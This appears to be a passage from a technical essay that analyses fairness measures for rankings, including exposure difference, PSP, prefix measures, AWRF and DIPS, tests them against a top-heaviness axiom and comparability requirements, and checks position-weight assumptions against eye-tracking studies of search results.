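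*Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (2021) uses the obvious remedy of treating every position as a cutoff. The discount then has to use log₂(k + 1), because log₂(k) is zero at the first position. Swapping items from different groups at positions k and k + 1 changes only the share at cutoff k, by 1/k. After multiplication by b(k), the change is 1 for the swap of first and second place, 0.167 for third and fourth, and 0.077 for fifth and sixth. The changes shrink quickly down the ranking, so the measure should pass.

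rND still fails the axiom because it ignores whether the share of Bs is above or below the target. *hyperFA*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the share of Bs in the top one can only be 0 or 1. With two groups of equal size, the target is 0.5 and both values are equally far from it, so swapping first and second place never changes rND, however long the list. The axiom requires this swap to change the score more than any matching swap lower down.

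Swaps lower down can still change the score. In A B A A B B, moving the B in fifth place above the A in fourth raises B's share of the top four from 0.25 to the target of 0.5, so the sum falls by 0.25 × 0.431 = 0.108. Moving the B in second place above the A in first does not change the sum.

rKL has the same problem. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of shares is from another:

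P × log(P/p) + (1 − P) × log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

If p is 0.5, this gives an all-A prefix the same value as an all-B one. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes LinkedIn's version, which computes the divergence at every position. The paper lists as a disadvantage that the score is the same whichever group is under-represented at the top, when men and women have equal targets. So swapping a man in first place with a woman in second does not change the score.

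rRD is stranger still. It uses the ratio of Bs to As in each prefix, and Yang and Stoyanovich set the ratio to 0 when either number is 0. A top place held by a B therefore counts the same as one held by an A, whatever the sizes of the groups. They advise using rRD only when the protected group is a minority, but this advice doesn't solve the problem at first place.

Chance also has the most influence on the smallest prefixes. If we shuffle three As and three Bs at random, the first three places all go to one group one time in ten, and the first place always goes entirely to one group. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues therefore flag a list only if its top-k counts differ from the target by more than random selection would plausibly produce. Prefix measures make no allowance for chance, and they give the most weight to the smallest prefixes, where group shares are noisiest.

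### How AWRF overshoots its target

AWRF adds up exposure over the whole list, so it has none of the problems with cutoffs. Schumacher and colleagues compare the groups' shares of exposure with their target shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two sets of shares from their midpoint. The result is zero when exposure matches the targets exactly.

Their counterexample is again A B A B A B, but the six candidates now come from a larger population that is 56% A and 44% B. Group A has 1.887 of the total position weight of 3.305, or 57.1%, which is slightly more than its 56% target.

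| Order | A's share of exposure | Difference from 0.560 | Divergence (hundred-thousandths) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B (original) | 0.571 | +0.011 | 8.83 | |
| A B B A A B (positions 3 and 4 swapped) | 0.550 | −0.010 | 7.32 | 1.51 |
| A B A B B A (positions 5 and 6 swapped) | 0.562 | +0.002 | 0.21 | 8.62 |

Swapping third and fourth place moves more than twice as much exposure as swapping fifth and sixth. But it takes A's share from above the target to almost as far below it, so the divergence hardly changes, even though the disadvantaged group is now A instead of B. Swapping fifth and sixth leaves A's share just above the target, so it changes the divergence almost six times as much.

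For small differences, the divergence is roughly proportional to the squared distance from the target. If A's share starts x above its target and a swap lowers it by s, the squared distance changes by s × |s − 2x|. A swap that lowers the share by 2x therefore leaves the squared distance unchanged, because the share ends as far below the target as it started above it. Here 2x is 0.022 and the larger swap lowers the share by 0.021, so the divergence barely changes.

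The divergences in this example are tiny, and one might dismiss it as a curiosity. But the same thing can happen at the top of the list with larger numbers and equal targets. Take the complete list A B A B B A, with three equally qualified candidates from each group:

| Swap | Change in ED | Change in the size of ED | Change in AWRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 2 | 0.246 | 0.026 | 0.0010 |
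| Positions 3 and 4 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.0016 |

The top swap changes ED from −0.136 to +0.110, while the lower swap changes it from −0.136 to only −0.090, so ED passes the axiom on this list. The absolute value of ED fails because the top swap lowers it only to 0.110, while the lower swap lowers it to 0.090. AWRF also fails.

Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with another distance would not help, because any distance that grows on both sides of the target can fall as swaps move the ranking toward the target and rise again as they move it past. Accuracy scores don't have this problem because a list can't be too accurate, so correcting a mistake near the top of a search result always improves it. A fairness score has its target somewhere in the middle, so a swap that helps one group can overshoot it.

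AWRF satisfies deepness whenever neither swap crosses the target, because a larger step toward or away from the target then changes the distance more. It can violate deepness only when the list is already fairly close to fair. But for rND with every position as a cutoff, swapping first and second place always crosses the target, because the top-one share changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

So the verdict on AWRF seems too harsh. If a swap turns a list that is slightly unfair to B into one that is almost as unfair to A, a measure of overall unfairness should hardly change. The deepness axiom makes more sense for a measure of how well one group is doing. An auditor could limit the axiom to swaps that keep the list on the same side of the target, and AWRF would then pass. PSP would still fail, as would the prefix measures with cutoffs at every tenth place.

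### Scores for auditing and scores for training

Only signed measures, such as ED, show which group is disadvantaged. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending, as predicted by a software package. With Black defendants as the protected group, rND, which is unsigned, was 0.44. This indicates considerable imbalance, but not whether Black defendants were concentrated at the top or the bottom. The direction matters because a high place in a risk ranking is bad for the defendant.

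The argument for unsigned measures comes from training. An optimiser adjusts a ranking system to make a score, the loss, as small as possible. Schumacher and colleagues observe that a fairness measure can serve as a loss, or as part of one, only if its best value is its minimum or maximum. The best value of ED is 0, in the middle of its range. Minimising ED would put every A above every B, and maximising it would put every B above every A.

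Squaring ED or taking its absolute value puts the best value at the minimum, but both operations break deepness and hide which group is worse off. Having the best value at the minimum is useful for optimisation, which Yang and Stoyanovich had in mind when they designed their measures. They preferred rKL to rND partly because rND has a kink at zero, which is awkward for gradient-based optimisers.

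In their own experiment, on 1,000 German loan applicants with under-25s as the protected group, they kept an existing parity term, based on clusters of applicants, in the loss and used the three prefix measures only to track the results. All three measures fell to low values, but accuracy suffered considerably in one of the two rankings they tried.

One way around the trade-off is to train with an unsigned score and audit with a signed one, which adds little work because both use the same exposure figures. Another is to make fairness a constraint, as Singh and Joachims do, because the best value of ED then doesn't have to be at its extreme.

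A third option is to penalise only disadvantage to the protected group. The penalty is −ED when ED is negative and zero otherwise. In A B A B B A, swapping first and second place removes the whole penalty of 0.136, while swapping third and fourth removes 0.046. The penalty never changes more for the lower of two matching swaps, but it can change equally for both, for example when B is already ahead. However, it ignores any disadvantage to group A.

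### Repairing the measures that fail

The simplest repair is to remove the absolute values. Schumacher and colleagues note that rND and rRD would then show which group is disadvantaged, but warn that the scores might no longer have fixed limits. They should still have limits if the normaliser stays the same, because a signed sum cannot exceed the unsigned sum in magnitude, so the score would stay between −1 and +1.

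With every position as a cutoff, signed rND also satisfies deepness, because the swap at position k changes the sum by b(k)/k. In fact it turns into an exposure measure. A B at position i adds to her group's share in every prefix from i downwards, so her position weight is

b(i)/i + b(i+1)/(i+1) + … + b(n)/n

For six candidates, the weights are 1, 0.40, 0.21, 0.11, 0.05 and 0, after leaving out the final term (which is the same for everyone) and scaling first place to 1. They fall much more steeply than the usual logarithmic weights. Even without a discount, the weight would drop by 1/k after position k, so counting shares at every position is enough to make the measure top-heavy.

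The drawback of signed rND is that good and bad prefixes can cancel out. In B A A A B B, group B has less than half of the top three, top four and top five places, but signed rND is still positive, at 0.270 before normalisation, because B holds first place. Anyone who wants balance throughout the list has reason to prefer the unsigned version.

Removing the absolute values does not rescue rRD, since its top-one ratio is 0 whichever group holds first place. For AWRF the repair works, but produces little that is new. In a complete list whose targets are the groups' shares of the population,

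(B's share of exposure) − (B's target share) = ED × |A| × |B| / (n × total position weight)

The last factor is fixed for a given list length and group sizes, so the signed version of AWRF is ED on a different scale.

Pairwise measures need a different repair because they have no position weights. Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023), in *Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps*, take the point of view of the people who supply the items. A seller has a grievance for each less relevant item ranked above hers. Older pairwise measures count all these grievances equally, which amounts to assuming that readers are equally likely to look at every position. Fabris and colleagues instead weight each grievance by the visibility of the less relevant item.

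The DIPS measure adds up the grievances of one group against the other and gives ties between equally relevant items a weight between 0 and 1. Two older measures, inter-group inaccuracy and rank equality error, ignore ties, so a system could settle every tie in favour of one group without changing either score.

Fabris and colleagues describe DIPS as top-heavy, and we can test whether it satisfies the axiom. Suppose all candidates are equally relevant and the tie weight is 1. When a B moves up from position k+1 to k, past an A, group B's total grievance falls by

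b(k) + r × [b(k) − b(k+1)]

where r is the number of Bs further down. The first term is the grievance of the B who moved, which disappears. The second arises because the A is now one place lower, and therefore a little less visible to readers, so the remaining Bs below have less to resent.

If the weights fall down the list and the drop from one weight to the next never grows, both terms get smaller further down the list, so DIPS passes. A smaller tie weight scales every change down equally, so DIPS still passes unless the tie weight is zero. With a zero tie weight, none of these swaps has any effect and DIPS fails.

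The next table compares the measures on the ranking A B A B A B with equal targets. The prefix measures use every position as a cutoff. The values for DIPS and the prefix measures are unnormalised.

| Measure | Positions 1 and 2 | Positions 3 and 4 | Positions 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED | 0.246 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| PSP | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| rND | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rRD | 0 | 0.250 | 0.064 |
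| Signed rND | 1 | 0.167 | 0.077 |
| DIPS, tie weight 1 | 1.738 | 0.569 | 0.387 |

DIPS is less top-heavy than ED on this list: the first swap changes its score 4.5 times as much as the last. It also requires a weaker assumption about readers. When the weights fall in equal steps, ED is equivalent to PSP and fails the axiom, but DIPS still passes because each grievance depends on the weight of a place as well as the drop to the next one.

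Weights that fall with rank are not enough on their own to satisfy the axiom. For example, the weights 1, 0.98, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 model a reader who loses patience after three candidates. With these weights, the top swap changes DIPS by 1.04, but swapping third and fourth place changes it by 1.20.

DIPS has the same problem when used for training. If all candidates are equally relevant, group B's grievance is zero only when every B is above every A, so an optimiser that minimised it would put the Bs first. Subtracting one group's grievance from the other's gives a signed measure that also passes the axiom, but its fair value is again in the middle of its range. Fabris and colleagues stress that DIPS measures the injustice suppliers can observe, which might affect their loyalty to a platform, rather than exposure. A group could have few such grievances and still receive little attention.

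Another approach weights the swaps themselves. In *The General Stability of Ranking*, Chen and Jagadish (2026) study how much a published ranking, such as one of universities, would change under slightly different scoring formulas. They adapt a position-weighted version of Kendall's tau, a distance that counts the pairs two rankings put in opposite orders. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, swapping the top two of four items gives a distance of 1/4, while swapping the bottom two gives 1/64. An adjacent swap adds the square of the lower position's weight to the distance, so swaps nearer the top count more as long as the weights decrease down the ranking.

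That is a distance between two rankings, however, not a measure of fairness. To measure fairness with it, an auditor would have to choose a fair reference list, and usually either many lists qualify or, as with the six people above, none is exactly fair by ED.

Weighted swaps also make fair lists harder to compute. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) describes an algorithm that swaps neighbours until a ranking meets a fairness requirement, with the aim of staying close to the original order. If all swaps have the same weight, its result is optimal. If the weights differ, the algorithm makes the useful swap with the lowest weight at each step, which no longer guarantees the lowest total weight.

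## Conflicts with other requirements on a fairness measure

Deepness compares two swaps in the same list. Auditors often need to compare different lists, such as this year's applicants with last year's, or a job that drew 20 people with one that drew 500. Schumacher and colleagues set four requirements for such comparisons, all for complete lists of equally relevant candidates:

- Invariance to length: the best and worst scores that group B can get do not change when the list grows and B's share of it stays the same.
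- Invariance to group share: these two scores do not change when B's share changes and the length stays the same.
- Symmetric penalties: putting every B last is as far from the fair value as putting every B first. The distance may be a difference or a ratio.
- Optimality of random rankings: the average score over all possible orders is the fair value.

| Requirement | ED | ER | AWRF and prefix measures | PSP |
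|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepness | yes | yes | no | no |
| Invariance to length | no | no | no | yes |
| Invariance to group share | no | no | no | yes |
| Symmetric penalties | no | no | no | yes |
| Optimality of random rankings | yes | no | no | yes |

The measures that use relevance behave like ED or ER here, because they reduce to one or the other when everyone has relevance 1. So none of the eleven measures satisfies both deepness and any of the first three comparability requirements. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that PSP may be the best choice for complete lists, unless the user also needs deepness.

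PSP divides by the number of cross-group pairs, so it always runs from −1 to 1 and can be compared across lists. *Fair Pairs* (2024) uses a similar normalisation to compare ranking errors between groups. It divides the number of wrongly ordered pairs that involve a group's members by the number of all pairs that involve them, which keeps the error between 0 and 1 whatever the size of the group. The study measures exposure separately.

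### How the extremes move

Schumacher and colleagues tested the requirements on synthetic rankings that placed the whole protected group either at the top or at the bottom. In the first test, the protected group made up 30% of the list, and the length rose from 20 to 500 in steps of ten. As the list grew, the extremes of the exposure measures moved towards the fair value. The formula for ED gives a worst possible value for group B of −0.163 in a list of 20 and −0.038 in a list of 500. An ED of −0.038 therefore means the worst possible treatment in the long list but a fairly mild imbalance in the short one.

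In the second test the length was 100 and the protected share rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Again, none of the position-weighted measures kept its extremes. All of them except rRD also rated a list with the minority at the bottom as closer to fair than a list with the majority at the bottom. For ten women and ninety men, the formulas give:

| Measure | All women last | All women first |
|---|---|---|
| ED, logarithmic weights | −0.064 | +0.272 |
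| ED, geometric weights, p = 0.8 | −0.056 | +0.440 |
| PSP | −1 | +1 |

With logarithmic weights, women in the last ten places get about 30% less attention on average than the men. With geometric weights they get practically none, yet ED is still only −0.056. The ninety men share a total weight of 5, an average of about 0.056, and ED can't fall below minus that average. ED can therefore be close to zero even when the women get practically no attention.

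Unsigned measures have the same weakness. On a scale where 1 is fair, rND with a cutoff at every tenth place scores a ranking 0.63 when all ten women are last and 0 when they are all first.

Schumacher and colleagues warn that such measures may hide discrimination against small minorities, which often already suffer from it. They also expect problems in training, because a loss function is more sensitive to populations where the measure has a wide range, such as those with very few protected candidates. They suspect that the logarithmic weights, which ensure deepness, cause much of the problem, and call for further work.

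### Whether the conflict is logical

The derivation that follows is not from their paper. Suppose that B is the smaller group, with m of the n candidates. Let T be the total position weight of the list, and let O be the weight of the first m and the last m places together. Then

(highest ED) − |lowest ED| = (n × O − 2m × T) / (m × (n − m))

This is zero only if the places at the two ends of the list have the same average weight as the whole list. With one B, that means b(1) + b(n) = 2T/n. With two Bs, the first two and last two weights must add up to 4T/n. Subtracting the first condition from the second gives b(2) + b(n−1) = 2T/n as well, so

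b(1) − b(2) = b(n−1) − b(n)

Symmetric penalties for every group size require the first drop in weight to equal the last, whereas deepness requires the first to be larger in any list of four or more. So ED can't satisfy both, whatever curve its weights follow. Linear weights give symmetric penalties, but they make ED a multiple of PSP.

If the drop in weight shrinks at every step down the list, the ends of the list always have a higher average weight than the middle, so burying a minority always moves ED less than favouring it. Schumacher and colleagues are right to suspect the weights, but the cause is the curvature that deepness requires, and logarithmic weights are only one example of it. The geometric weights in the table are even more lopsided.

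However, we can rescale ED by dividing positive values by the highest value possible for that population, and negative values by the absolute value of the lowest. Rampisela repairs several fairness measures for recommender systems in a similar way, rescaling each user's score between those of the fairest and least fair attainable lists before averaging over users. In some cases these lists can't be identified from the formula, so Rampisela finds them by simulating every possible ranking of a few items. The repair covers only yes-or-no relevance, and only cases with a single round of rankings or a fixed ranking policy.

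Rescaled ED ranges from −1 to 1 for every ranking length and group share, and its penalties are symmetric. It also keeps deepness because it always rises when ED does, which is the same reason the exposure ratio has deepness.

After rescaling, the scores of random rankings no longer average zero. With three candidates, one of them protected, the rescaled scores for first, second and third place are 1, −0.377 and −1, which average −0.126. With ten candidates and one protected, the average is −0.324. An employer who ranked candidates at random would therefore appear, on average, to discriminate substantially against the protected candidate.

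This happens because the positive and negative values of ED cancel out over all orders, and rescaling then divides the positive ones by a larger number. If the two groups are the same size, the two divisors are equal and random rankings still score zero on average. An auditor who only compares groups of equal size can therefore have both deepness and comparability.

For unequal groups, a list of three shows where the difficulty lies, and the argument applies to any measure. Let the scores be v1, v2 and v3 when the only protected candidate is first, second or third, and let v be the fair value. Symmetric penalties, taken as differences, mean that v1 − v = v − v3. If random rankings are fair on average, then v1 + v2 + v3 = 3v. Together these give v2 = v, and therefore

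v1 − v2 = v2 − v3

Moving from second to first place must count exactly as much as moving from third to second.

Penalties that are symmetric as ratios can avoid the conflict for some lists but not all. Scores of 1.5, 0.833 and 0.667 average to a fair value of 1, their extremes are reciprocals, and the step to first place is the larger one. But a list of two, with one candidate from each group, has only two possible orders. If the extremes must be the same in every population, these orders score 1.5 and 0.667, which average 1.083 instead of 1.

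The axiom as written does not apply to a list of three, because it requires two candidates from each group. The reason for the axiom still applies, however, because if first place is special, that is also true for a lone protected candidate.

In longer lists, all five requirements can hold at once under the axiom as written. Take every possible arrangement of the two groups and score a ranking by

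(arrangements with a lower ED − arrangements with a higher ED) / (all arrangements − 1)

The highest and lowest scores are always 1 and −1, and the average over random rankings is exactly 0. Deepness still holds because a higher ED always gives a higher score. Of the 20 arrangements of three As and three Bs, five have a lower ED than A B A B A B and 14 have a higher one, so its score is −9/19, or −0.474. Swapping its first and second places raises the score by 0.632, while swapping its fifth and sixth raises it by 0.105.

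Such a measure is what Cartier van Dissel and colleagues call a probabilistic metric, which compares a ranking with a model of random rankings. Its drawback is that it measures how unusual an order is, not how much attention a group loses. With 500 candidates in each group, nearly all random orders have an ED very close to zero, so an attention gap of about 8% would score below −0.99, almost the same as putting one whole group last. In the list of three, the measure gives 1, 0 and −1, just like PSP.

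So the requirements do not strictly contradict each other, but every way around the conflict has a drawback, and which drawback matters depends on the comparison. Plain ED is enough for comparing two versions of a system that rank the same applicants, because its range is the same for both.

### Only one candidate can be first

Suppose two equally good applicants, A and B, one from each group, compete for one job after another. If the system always ranks A first, A gets a position weight of 1 each time and B gets 0.631. If it alternates which applicant comes first, both average 0.815.

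A single list of two is unfair under any measure. In longer lists, PSP is easier to satisfy than ED. The order A B B A has a PSP of 0, since B is ahead in two pairs and behind in two, but its ED with logarithmic weights is −0.150, because the A in first place gains more than the A in last place loses. Giving first place a high weight makes it harder to find one fixed order that is fair.

One response, called amortised fairness, is to judge a series of rankings together. In the version that Biega and colleagues proposed in 2018, each candidate's share of the attention accumulated over the series should be proportional to relevance. For the two alternating applicants, the gap in average attention is 0.369 after one ranking, 0 after two, 0.123 after three and about 0.004 after 101.

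Biega and colleagues add up the gaps between attention and relevance over all individuals. *What's in a Query* (2025) objects that a sum may hide serious unfairness to a few. A total gap of 1 among 100 sellers could mean a gap of 0.01 for each seller or a gap of 1 for a single seller. The paper therefore uses the worst case instead of the sum.

Another response is to draw the ranking at random each time. A candidate's exposure is then the expected position weight over all the rankings the system might produce. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) credits Diaz and colleagues (2020) with this concept of expected exposure and the argument that fairness should depend on it.

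When candidates differ in relevance, the lottery can be weighted. In the example by Singh and Joachims, the best man has a relevance of 0.80 and the best woman 0.77. To give these two exposure in proportion to relevance, the man should come first 54% of the time, whereas sorting by relevance would put him first every time.

Oosterhuis and colleagues train systems that run such lotteries using the Plackett–Luce model, which fills first place by a weighted draw, then second place by a draw among the remaining documents, and so on. One of their fairness losses compares the ratio of exposure to relevance for every pair of documents. Another multiplies instead of dividing, because the ratio is undefined for a document with zero relevance. Their contribution is mainly practical, since a developer can write any loss as a function of expected exposure and standard software handles the rest of the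 training.

*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2022) gives an example in which choosing the ranking by lottery helps. Several companies use the same recruitment system to rank the same candidates. If the ranking is fixed, every company sees the same people at the top, and a group ranked lower because of biased scores is at a disadvantage at every company. When there are many groups, no fixed ranking can place members of all of them near the top.

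They want each list to include a minimum and maximum number from each group, and they set three axioms for the lottery:

- Members of the same group keep their order of merit.
- Every permitted combination of group sizes is equally likely.
- Given the places already filled and the number from each group, any two groups are equally likely to take the next two places in either order.

They prove that exactly one lottery satisfies all three. It draws the number of places for each group, draws an arrangement of the groups, and then fills each group's places in order of merit. The lottery never compares merit across groups, where they consider the data least reliable.

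Every list from this lottery meets the limits on how many places each group gets, but the order is fair only on average. If the draw gives two places to each group, the order A A B B comes up one time in six, and a company that runs a single search may see only that list.

The fairness score of a randomized ranking depends on whether ED is averaged before or after taking its absolute value. If a system tosses a coin to choose between A B and B A, ED is −0.369 half the time and +0.369 the other half. The average ED is 0, which is perfectly fair, but the average absolute value is 0.369, the same as if the system always showed one order. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, compare the first calculation to a long session with many rankings for one query and the second to a short session with only one. They prefer the second for judging single queries, because each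 query then produces one ranking.

I expect sellers on a busy marketplace to care mostly about their average position, since luck evens out over thousands of searches. An applicant for one job is ranked only once. A random ranking gives her an equal chance of first place beforehand, which has some value, but only one applicant can end up there.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Rankings also have to be useful to the reader. Suppose that a B is directly below an A whose relevance is higher by g. Swapping them lowers DCG (NDCG before dividing by the best possible sum) by g times the weight drop. It raises ED by the same weight drop times a factor that depends only on the group sizes. The ratio of DCG lost to ED gained therefore doesn't depend on the weight drop. A swap at the top reduces accuracy more than the same swap lower down, but it increases fairness more in the same proportion.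 The swaps that lose the least accuracy for a given gain in fairness are those between candidates of similar relevance, wherever they are in the list.

With PSP, every swap improves fairness by the same amount. The loss of accuracy still depends on position, so the swaps that reduce accuracy least tend to be near the bottom. In a list of six with equal gaps in relevance, swapping fifth and sixth place lowers DCG by a twelfth as much as swapping first and second. Some researchers instead measure accuracy without regard to position, using the pairs that end up in the wrong order, each weighted by its gap in relevance. The next table shows that what matters is whether the fairness and accuracy measures treat position the same way.

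| Accuracy measure | Fairness by ED | Fairness by PSP |
|---|---|---|
| DCG | position makes no difference | swaps are cheapest near the bottom |
| Misordered pairs, weighted by relevance gap | swaps are cheapest near the top | position makes no difference |

When DCG and ED are the two measures, adding the same bonus to the relevance of every B and then sorting gives the best compromise for a single list. A larger bonus favours B more. In the example by Singh and Joachims, a bonus of 0.025 for each of the three women makes men and women alternate.

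But no single bonus suits every list. Singh and colleagues prove that a system which scores each candidate in advance and then sorts can't always reach the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because a score depends only on the individual, while a list's fairness depends on who else is in it. For instance, if everyone is equally relevant, putting all the As first is less unfair, as measured by the size of ED, when B is the minority than when A is. Adding random noise to the scores doesn't solve the problem in general.

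The proof excludes weights for which the sums b(1) + b(n), b(2) + b(n−1) and so on are all equal. ED has symmetric penalties for exactly these weights, which include linear weights but not the usual curves.

In the simulation, each list had eight documents drawn from five types. The best possible scores and a trained Plackett–Luce model performed about equally well, and both did clearly worse than an exhaustive search through all orders. A method that built each list one place at a time, keeping the four most promising partial lists, came close to the exhaustive search. On lists of ten defendants from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores, this method also did at least as well as the trained model over most of the range.

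Some work on this trade-off ignores position. *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares a fairness requirement to a sales tax on suppliers, part of which reaches users as lost accuracy. The paper measures a user's benefit by adding up the scores of the items on her list. Reordering the same items doesn't change that sum, so the measure can't show how much she loses when another item on her list moves into first place.

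### Fair Bubble Sort and the top ten

*Fair Bubble Sort* uses an accuracy measure that depends on position and a fairness measure that doesn't. The method is for attributes such as age, which have no natural groups. It checks, for every pair of people, whether the older one ranks higher or lower. Fairness is 1 if the two outcomes are equally common and 0 if all pairs go the same way. For an attribute with only two values, a perfect score is the same as a PSP of 0.

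Each of the algorithm's swaps reverses one pair, so the imbalance in the original list determines how many swaps it needs to reach a chosen level of fairness, and only their positions can vary. The standard version for weighted distances makes the swap with the smallest score gap at each step, regardless of position. The FBS-NDCG variant multiplies that gap by the drop in position weight, which penalizes swaps near the top more heavily.

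The researchers tested both versions on four datasets. In each row, the two versions have the same pairwise fairness. NDCG@10 is NDCG over the first ten places, with the original scores as relevance.

| Dataset (score; attribute) | Items | Fairness at start | Fairness after | NDCG@10, standard | NDCG@10, FBS-NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk score; age) | 7,214 | 0.72 | 0.995 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
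| German Credit (loan amount; age) | 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Law School (admission test; college grades) | 18,692 | 0.85 | 0.998 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Communities and Crime (violent crime rate; poverty rate) | 1,994 | 0.56 | 0.991 | 0.826 | 1.000 |

FBS-NDCG succeeds from the reader's point of view, because the list becomes almost perfectly fair by the pairwise measure and the first ten places lose almost no accuracy. Random orders also have a pairwise fairness of about 1, but their NDCG@10 is only 0.18 to 0.78.

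The result is less reassuring for the candidates, because FBS-NDCG keeps the top accurate by making the swaps that reduce accuracy lower down. If the original top ten came mostly from one end of the attribute's range, the new top ten may still do so, and the pairwise score would not show this. The paper doesn't report the attributes of the top ten, so this is an inference. It is weakest for COMPAS, where 7,214 people share ten possible scores. Many of them must be tied, and the algorithm can swap tied people without reducing accuracy, even at the top.

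Another of the paper's tests supports the concern, although it covers only the standard version. The researchers divided each list into thirds and measured the distances between the thirds' attribute distributions, in standard deviations of the attribute. With the fairness requirement at its maximum, the largest distance fell from 1.26 to 0.40 on Communities and Crime and from 0.94 to 0.48 on COMPAS, but clear differences remained.

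A ranking can be pairwise fair even when one group holds first place, because pairwise fairness concerns average positions. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) proves that if a recommender system is pairwise fair, the items that users click on, at a given level of engagement, have the same expected position in every group. In the ranking A B B A, for example, both groups have the same average position, but group A holds first place.

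If the requirement had been on ED between two groups, FBS-NDCG could not have preserved the top of the ranking so easily. In a list of 100 with logarithmic weights, swapping first and second place changes ED about 1,100 times as much as swapping the last two. Swaps near the bottom would still have reduced accuracy only slightly, but they would have barely improved fairness.

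## Experiments on what readers look at

Exposure difference is most sensitive to the top of a list because its weights are based on the assumption that readers look there most. Eye-tracking can test this assumption. A camera follows the reader's gaze, and software picks out fixations, the pauses of roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds in which the eye takes in information. Researchers can use fixations to calculate how long a reader looked at each search result, or on what share of pages she looked at it at all.

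Few people doubt that readers pay less attention to items lower on a page. Deepness also requires that attention drop by less with each step down, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### The first two results

In *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*, Granka, Joachims and Gay (2004) asked students at an American university to answer ten questions with Google. The students had to find a particular website for half the questions and a fact for the other half. The researchers recruited 36 students and got complete recordings from 26, covering 397 queries. The students took 7.78 seconds on average to choose a result. They looked at the first and second results for almost the same time and at the third for much less. They spent about the same time on each of the sixth to tenth results.

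Joachims, Granka and colleagues used the same ten-question design in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) and had usable recordings from 29 of 34 students. They measured the share of pages on which a student looked at each result at least once. This share was again almost equal for the first two results and dropped faster after the second.

They also found that attention dropped sharply around the sixth or seventh result, because only the first five or six usually fitted on the screen. Once students had scrolled, they divided their attention more equally among the sixth to tenth results. Attention dropped sharply again after the tenth result, the last on the page.

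These students' attention hardly changed between first and second place, fell more over the next places, and dropped again at the edge of the screen and the end of the page. Logarithmic weights instead fall in steadily shrinking steps, with the largest drop between first and second place.

The two papers give the same average age (20.3) and the same numbers of men and women, so they seem to describe one group of students and are not independent evidence. *Eye tracking and online search*, a survey of the field by Lorigo, Haridasan and colleagues from the same team, traces several of the best-known papers to two experiments.

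### A measured curve against the logarithmic one

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer article about the same students, gives figures for each position. For clicks on each of the first six results, it reports how often the student had already looked at each of the six. Before a click on the first result, for example, students had looked at the second 56.8% of the time and at the sixth 4.3% of the time.

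The article doesn't give the number of clicks behind each percentage, but we can reconstruct it. The smallest whole numbers that fit are 139 clicks on the first result, then 21, 23, 15, 11 and 11. Adding up the views over these 220 clicks gives a single curve:

| Position | Share viewed before the click | Relative to first place | Logarithmic weight | Geometric weight, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
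| 1 | 81% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 11% | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The logarithmic curve falls too fast at first and then too slowly. It assigns sixth place more than a third of the attention that first place gets, whereas the students gave it about a seventh. Geometric weights with p = 0.7 fit much better, and they satisfy deepness.

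The measured curve also satisfies it, but only narrowly. Views fall by 41, 38, 35, 18 and 22 from each position to the next, and each drop is larger than any drop two or more places below it. But the first drop is only 1.2 times the third, compared with 5.3 times for the logarithmic weights, and the difference between 41 and 35 views could easily be due to chance.

This curve also leaves out pages on which the student clicked nothing or clicked only below sixth place. Students averaged 0.9 clicks per query, so many pages must have had no click. Someone who rejects the first result usually goes on to the second, so leaving out these pages probably exaggerates the gap between the two. That may be why first and second place are almost equal when all pages are included. An auditor who cares whether a result is seen, regardless of what is clicked, should use the data from all pages, where swapping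 the top two results matters less than the logarithmic weights imply.

### Swapping and reversing the results

Search engines are designed to put the best results at the top, so people may look at and click on those results because of their quality rather than their position. To separate the two effects, Joachims and colleagues ran a second experiment with 22 new students, 16 of whom gave usable recordings. Six saw Google's normal results, five saw them with the first two swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse order. When asked afterwards, none reported suspecting anything.

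Other people judged how relevant each result looked from its short description. The next table combines the normal and swapped conditions and shows the number of pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. Students clicked neither result on more than half of all pages.

| Judges' view of the top two | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
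| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

The middle row comes closest to the case of equally qualified candidates. Students looked at the two results about equally often but clicked the first result five times as often as the second. Joachims and colleagues attribute this to trust in the search engine's ranking. The counts come from only 11 students, and pages from the same student are not independent, so the five-to-one ratio is very rough.

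This makes the case for deepness depend on how a candidate benefits from her rank. Moving from second to first place gains her little if she benefits from being seen, but it could gain her more than the logarithmic weights imply if she benefits from being chosen. For example, an employer who reads two applications with equal care but then prefers the top one still harms the second applicant.

However, the experiment tests only half of the axiom. It shows that a swap at the top affects clicks, but not that it affects them more than a swap lower down. A direct test would swap first and second place for some readers and fifth and sixth for others, keep relevance equal, and compare the effects. None of the experiments here did that.

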